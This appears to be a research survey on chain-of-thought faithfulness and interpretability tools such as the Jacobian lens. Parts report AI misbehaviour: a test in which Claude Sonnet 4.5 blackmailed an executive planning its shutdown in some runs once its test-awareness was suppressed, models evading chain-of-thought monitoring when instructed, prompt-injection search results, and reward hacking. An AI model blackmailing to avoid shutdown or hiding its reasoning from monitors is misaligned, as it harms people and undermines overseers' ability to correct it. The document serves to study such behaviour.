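If omissions partly result from training, different training should reduce them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought when it helps another model predict what the first would do in a different situation. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question that includes a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the same question without it.
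2. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
3. If the prediction is right, the chain counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain to state the influence of the cue, and the simulator checks the result.
4. Training makes faithful chains more likely and unfaithful ones less likely.

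The model may continue to follow the professor's advice, as long as its reasoning makes this clear. It must also avoid claiming an influence that did not exist, so Hase and Potts score the simulator by

**√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised)**

A simulator that detects 90% of influenced answers and recognises 80% of uninfluenced ones scores about 85%, while one that never reports an influence scores zero. Training raised this score by about 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B. Training didn't change the architecture, so the gain is further evidence that parallel computation doesn't prevent a model from reporting this kind of influence.

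The improvement did not extend to cues that argue against an answer, so the models may have learned to report only particular kinds of influence. With more varied changes to the question, such as asking about a different mixture of substances, the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points. Larger models gained more from the training, though they were not more faithful before it.

Predictability is also a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A simulator could predict every answer correctly from the false account that describes the parity tree as a running total, so the training would reward that account.

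### Less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Changes to a model can also make its reasoning less informative. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported in the GPT-6 Astra model card a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well someone reading the reasoning can detect misbehaviour.

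According to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits Emmons and colleagues' argument, since a model has more freedom over what it writes when it doesn't need the text to solve the task.

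The cause of the decrease is unclear. Astra reportedly uses looping, which adds computation between written tokens, but its training probably also differs from that of earlier models. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies following its example and taking looping further, until people can't follow a model's reasoning steps at all.

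### How people explain themselves

People also give reasons that did not cause their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings in a row. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it mattered. The models that Turpin and colleagues tested likewise chose options by position and gave other reasons.

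Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain their choices using common beliefs about what causes such choices, without observing the causes in themselves. Claude's explanation that it adds by carrying the 1 may have a similar origin, since people usually explain addition that way.

Barez and colleagues also compare chains of thought with the explanations of split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of the brain. In a well-known case, the half that controls speech saw a picture of a chicken claw, while the other saw a snowy scene. The patient's left hand, controlled by the half that had seen the snow, chose a picture of a shovel. He explained this choice by saying that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

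In split-brain patients, the speaking half of the brain had no access to the real reason for what the other half did. A transformer has no such break between the parts that produce an answer and the parts that later explain it. When Claude explained how it had added the numbers, its attention heads could in principle still read states from the positions where it had worked out the answer. Its false report therefore shows only that Claude did not use this information, not that the information was unavailable.

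Barez and colleagues call the split-brain comparison speculative and warn against treating models as people. They give three reasons to expect more from a model's explanations than from a person's. First, in critical professions, what people say can be checked against other evidence, such as official documents, whereas users often accept a chain of thought unchecked. Second, developers can train a model, even by accident, to give explanations that differ from its reasoning, and people don't normally undergo such training. Third, law and morality limit the examination of a person's thoughts, while researchers are free to inspect a model's activations and compare them with what it wrote.

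## Reading words directly from a model's activations

Researchers can also look for words in a model's activations without asking the model for an explanation. If a state in the middle of a forward pass contains something close to the word "spider", they can read it even if the model never writes it. How much they can learn this way depends on how much of the internal state can easily be put into words.

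### A small shared content among parallel processes

People can describe only a little of what their brains do. Bernard Baars's 1988 global workspace theory explains this by describing the brain as a collection of specialised processes, such as those for vision and movement, that run in parallel and mostly in isolation. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them. Some of these processes produce speech, so people can report what is in the workspace. The theory attributes the serial bottleneck in dual-task experiments to the workspace's limited capacity.

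In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe another sign of a workspace, called ignition. A faint stimulus either fades quickly or, after about a quarter of a second, sets off sustained activity across much of the brain. At the threshold, the same stimulus can do either.

A transformer's residual stream is also a shared channel, but it carries everything the components write. A workspace would be a small part of that content with a wider range of uses than the rest.

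### How the Jacobian lens works

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such a part in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They started from what the model can report, and searched for internal states that make it more likely to say a particular word, next or later in the text.

The logit lens, which Katz and Belinkov used to read "Argentina" from the middle of GPT-2, applies the output step directly to an intermediate state. It therefore depends on middle layers representing words the same way the last layer does, an assumption that is reasonable near the output but less so in earlier layers.

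The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first measures how the later layers transform a state. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a very small change in the state at one position would change the final state at that position and at later ones. They averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 texts:

***J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t***

*h*(ℓ, *t*) is the state after layer ℓ at position *t*. *J*(ℓ) is a square matrix that lists how much each number in the final state changes, on average, when a number in the earlier state changes. To read a state, the researchers multiply it by *J*(ℓ) and then apply the usual output step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

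Suppose a state has only two numbers. The last layer represents "spider" as (0, 1), but a middle layer represents it as (1, 0). The logit lens takes the inner product of these vectors, which is 0, so it doesn't detect the word. If raising the first number in the middle layer by 1 typically raises the second number in the last layer by 1, *J* turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the inner product is 1.

The averaging matters because a state can promote a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. These effects mostly cancel over many unrelated texts, leaving the words that the state generally promotes. The tuned lens instead trains a translation for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate step.

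*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares the J-lens and the logit lens on Google's Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens's top word was "spiders" in layers 22 to 24, whereas the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This single example illustrates how the J-lens can recover a word at an earlier layer.

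### How much of the state is in words

The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a weighted sum of these directions could reproduce almost any state in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the states that a small number of J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, can produce with weights of zero or more. The J-space part of any actual state is the nearest such combination.

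*J-Space* set the limit on the number of directions by adding them one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction of the state less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened after about 25 directions. Together, they never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. Most of the variation in the model's internal state therefore has no ready verbal form that the J-lens can detect. This doesn't mean that a tenth of the model's information is in words, because, as *J-Space* notes, variance is not a measure of information.

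The lens probably misses some verbal content, because it can show only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, shows up as two separate words. But when Gurnee and colleagues compared features from a sparse autoencoder with the J-space, only a small fraction lay close to it. Most of the others concerned syntax and low-level bookkeeping.

Readable content is also limited to certain layers. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens produces mostly noise, and in the last few it shows little besides the next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack such content or represent it in a form the lens can't read.

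### Testing the words by swapping them

The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so they were bound to have some influence on its reports. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these directions have the other properties of a human workspace. People can report what is in their workspace, control it deliberately, reason with it and use it for many purposes, while routine processing goes on without it.

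Their main intervention swaps two words. If a state has a value of 3 along the "soccer" direction and 0 along "rugby", the swap makes these values 0 and 3 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude gave that answer. After the swap, Claude answered "Rugby".

To test deliberate control, researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", although Claude wrote only the sentence. A concept appeared less often when Claude was told to ignore it than when Claude was told to think about it, but more often than when Claude was given no instruction.

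One test of reasoning used prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction in the model's activations changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answers directly. The two should have taken effect at the same depth if the "spider" direction worked only because it partly overlaps with "8".

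These swaps don't show that the J-space matters more than the rest of the state. For a fairer comparison, the researchers measured each concept's representation without the J-lens, split it into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each separately:

| What the swap changed | New item among the five likeliest reports | Answer to a two-step question changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
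| J-space part of the measured representation | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the concepts' variance in the first test and 10–15% in the second, yet it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder had its effect mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

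The evidence that many processes can use the same content is more mixed. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the same kind of swap succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the J-space before the swap, and swaps of number words succeeded least often. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them may not match the directions for the number tokens.

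### Information that the model uses without a word

The fifth property is that routine processing can happen without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when the passage contained a sentence in French.

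So the model had information about the language that the swap did not change. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens in all of these tasks, but only some answers depended on it. Someone who saw the word there while Claude was continuing the passage might wrongly conclude that Claude was using it to produce the next Spanish word.

In another test, Claude continued text with lines of a fixed width and broke them in about the right place, which requires tracking the number of characters. The J-lens showed no numbers during this task, but numbers appeared when Claude was asked for the length of a line and answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not affect where Claude broke lines. The same information can therefore be available in words during one task and only in some other form during another.

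### What survives when researchers remove the words

In a further experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words that the model was already likely to say next. They tried three ranges, which they called light, medium and heavy, and tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates this procedure by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely.

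| Little or no effect, even from heavy removal | Performance well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Questions that need several steps |
| Finding an answer in a given text | Open trivia questions |
| Classifying sentiment | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher |
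| | Writing sonnets |

Accuracy on questions that need several steps fell almost to zero when much of the J-space was removed. Removal affected performance on school maths problems much less when Claude wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think that written steps replace some of the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. This explanation agrees with the evidence on serial depth.

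Gurnee and colleagues interpret the results as a division between automatic and flexible processing. The table only partly fits this, since open trivia questions often need just one remembered fact. The tasks that survived also mostly involve choosing or copying an answer, while most of those that suffered involve producing one. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" could simply mean "independent of the J-space". Automatic tasks would then survive by definition, so the experiment could not count as evidence for the division. They also say they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space.

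### Capacity and serial access

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research, but they question how closely the J-space resembles a human workspace. Its apparent capacity of about 25 concepts is far above the three or four items people can typically hold in working memory. They suspect the count is too high because several tokens can describe one object or scene.

A test with lists of 80 words supports this. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words the model had read were in the J-lens at any point, counting all the middle layers together, and one or two were in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared after a few items, including words the model had not read yet. Claude was therefore representing the category, which the J-lens displayed as many words. When the list changed from animals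 to colours, the animal words disappeared almost at once.

Dehaene and Naccache had also asked for evidence of ignition. Anthropic's researchers fed Claude mixtures of the embeddings of two country names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In early layers, the model's internal state reflected the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the state switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed.

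In another test, Claude could hold two concepts at once but had difficulty combining a concept with multi-step arithmetic. The interference was moderate, and Dehaene and Naccache consider it unclear whether the model's limits resemble human limits.

Serial access also differs between brains and transformers. Recurrent loops in the brain can sustain and develop a thought for as long as needed, whereas a forward pass goes through its layers once. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the layers could serve as successive moments. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the J-lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at increasing depths, and patching confirmed that these depths mattered to the calculation. The model can continue a computation over several passes by writing text. It can also use attention to retrieve states from much earlier in the text, so it needs to keep things in mind less than a person does.

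The commentary by Dehaene and Naccache is not entirely independent of the research it assesses. They exchanged drafts with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey over several weeks, which led to several new experiments that improved the evidence.

### A privileged set or a single workspace

Anthropic published that commentary with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one of the other two, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness distinguish three claims. The weakest is that the model has a set of representations that it can report and reason with. The second is that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that this stream connects separate specialised modules, as global workspace theory describes.

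Butlin and colleagues find strong support only for the first claim. Gurnee and colleagues did find attention heads that preferentially copy J-space content between positions. With the top 1% of these heads disabled, Claude reported an artificially inserted concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Butlin and colleagues reply that such heads might copy only fragments of the J-space. They add that a method that selects directions for their effect on later output will tend to find influential ones, even if each works through a different mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of separate modules and don't know how content enters the J-space.

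How to describe a forward pass depends on whether the J-space holds a unified stream or only a set of reportable representations. The successive contents of a unified stream might make up something like a single line of thought, whereas a set of representations could belong to several computations running in parallel.

### Repeating the tests on an open model

The third commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 short texts. They found that swaps had a weak but positive effect on the model's reports, and they had moderate success getting it to hold a concept in mind. They also reproduced the finding that words in one language can be intermediate steps towards an answer in another.

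The tests of planning in poetry and of arithmetic did not replicate on Qwen. Nanda says this may be due to experimental error or to Qwen being a weaker model. For questions with two steps, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. He suggests that the questions were too easy. If "Paris" is roughly "France" plus a direction for "capital city", swapping the country also changes the capital, even if the model never computes the country first. Claude passed the test designed to exclude this explanation, but the evidence for a real intermediate step is much weaker on Qwen.

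Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it. The words the lens shows also depend on the model's vocabulary. After ambiguous sentences, Qwen's readouts often contained Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean". Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar states, which the lens can't show because English has no single token for them.

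### Words that the answer leaves out

The J-lens can show content that a model doesn't mention. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and ignored them in its reply. While it was reading them, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection", which suggests that Claude had identified the results as an attempt to manipulate it.

In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed these and related directions, the share of runs in which Claude's written reasoning called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda points out that the intervention may simply have stopped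 Claude from writing that the situation was a test, so that its later reasoning had no such statement to read back, whatever Claude had recognised internally.

### What a list of words does not say

Gurnee and colleagues describe a J-lens readout as a "bag of concepts". A readout that lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the legs belong to the spider or that there are eight of them. Nanda says the J-lens finds the variables in a computation but not the algorithm that connects them.

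The order in which words appear doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose a lens showed "Texas" in one layer and "Austin" in a later one for the prompt about Dallas. The model might have derived Austin from Texas, or it might have gotten Austin directly from Dallas and happened to represent Texas slightly earlier. Only an intervention can establish the connection, as the swap of "spider" and "ant" did.

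### Models that describe activations in sentences

Sentences can express relations that a list of words can't, so some researchers turn activations into free text. The simplest way is to patch an activation into a prompt that asks the model itself to describe it. Another is to train a language model on activations paired with questions and correct answers, as in LatentQA and activation oracles. In a natural-language autoencoder, one part writes a description of the activation and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't require a set of correct answers.

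Gurnee and colleagues note that these methods can describe relations and concepts of several words, but require much more computation than the J-lens and may produce details that are not in the activations. A language model that reads activations can also draw on what it learned in its own training. Suppose the original model processes a passage about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the reader model is asked which country the original model's activations represent. The reader model might decode "France" from the activations, but it might also decode only "Louvre" and infer the country from that, or guess from the question alone.

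All three readers would give the right answer, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Changing the state could:

| State given to the reader | Finds the country in the state | Infers it from recovered words | Guesses from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | France | France | France |
| "France" swapped for "China" | China | France | France |
| From a text about Japanese temples | Japan | Japan | France |

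The last row detects guessing, but only the swap distinguishes a reader that reports the original model's conclusion from one that draws its own. The swap can mislead, though, because most of the variance in a concept's representation lies outside the J-space. A reader that used this remaining variance might still answer "France" after the swap, even though it had read the country from the state.

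In Anthropic's tests with an automated auditing agent, the J-lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and about as well as natural-language autoencoders in some settings, but much worse at detecting problems such as reward hacking. Nanda was not confident that the reference answers used in this comparison were correct, because they relied on natural-language autoencoders, which he has doubts about.
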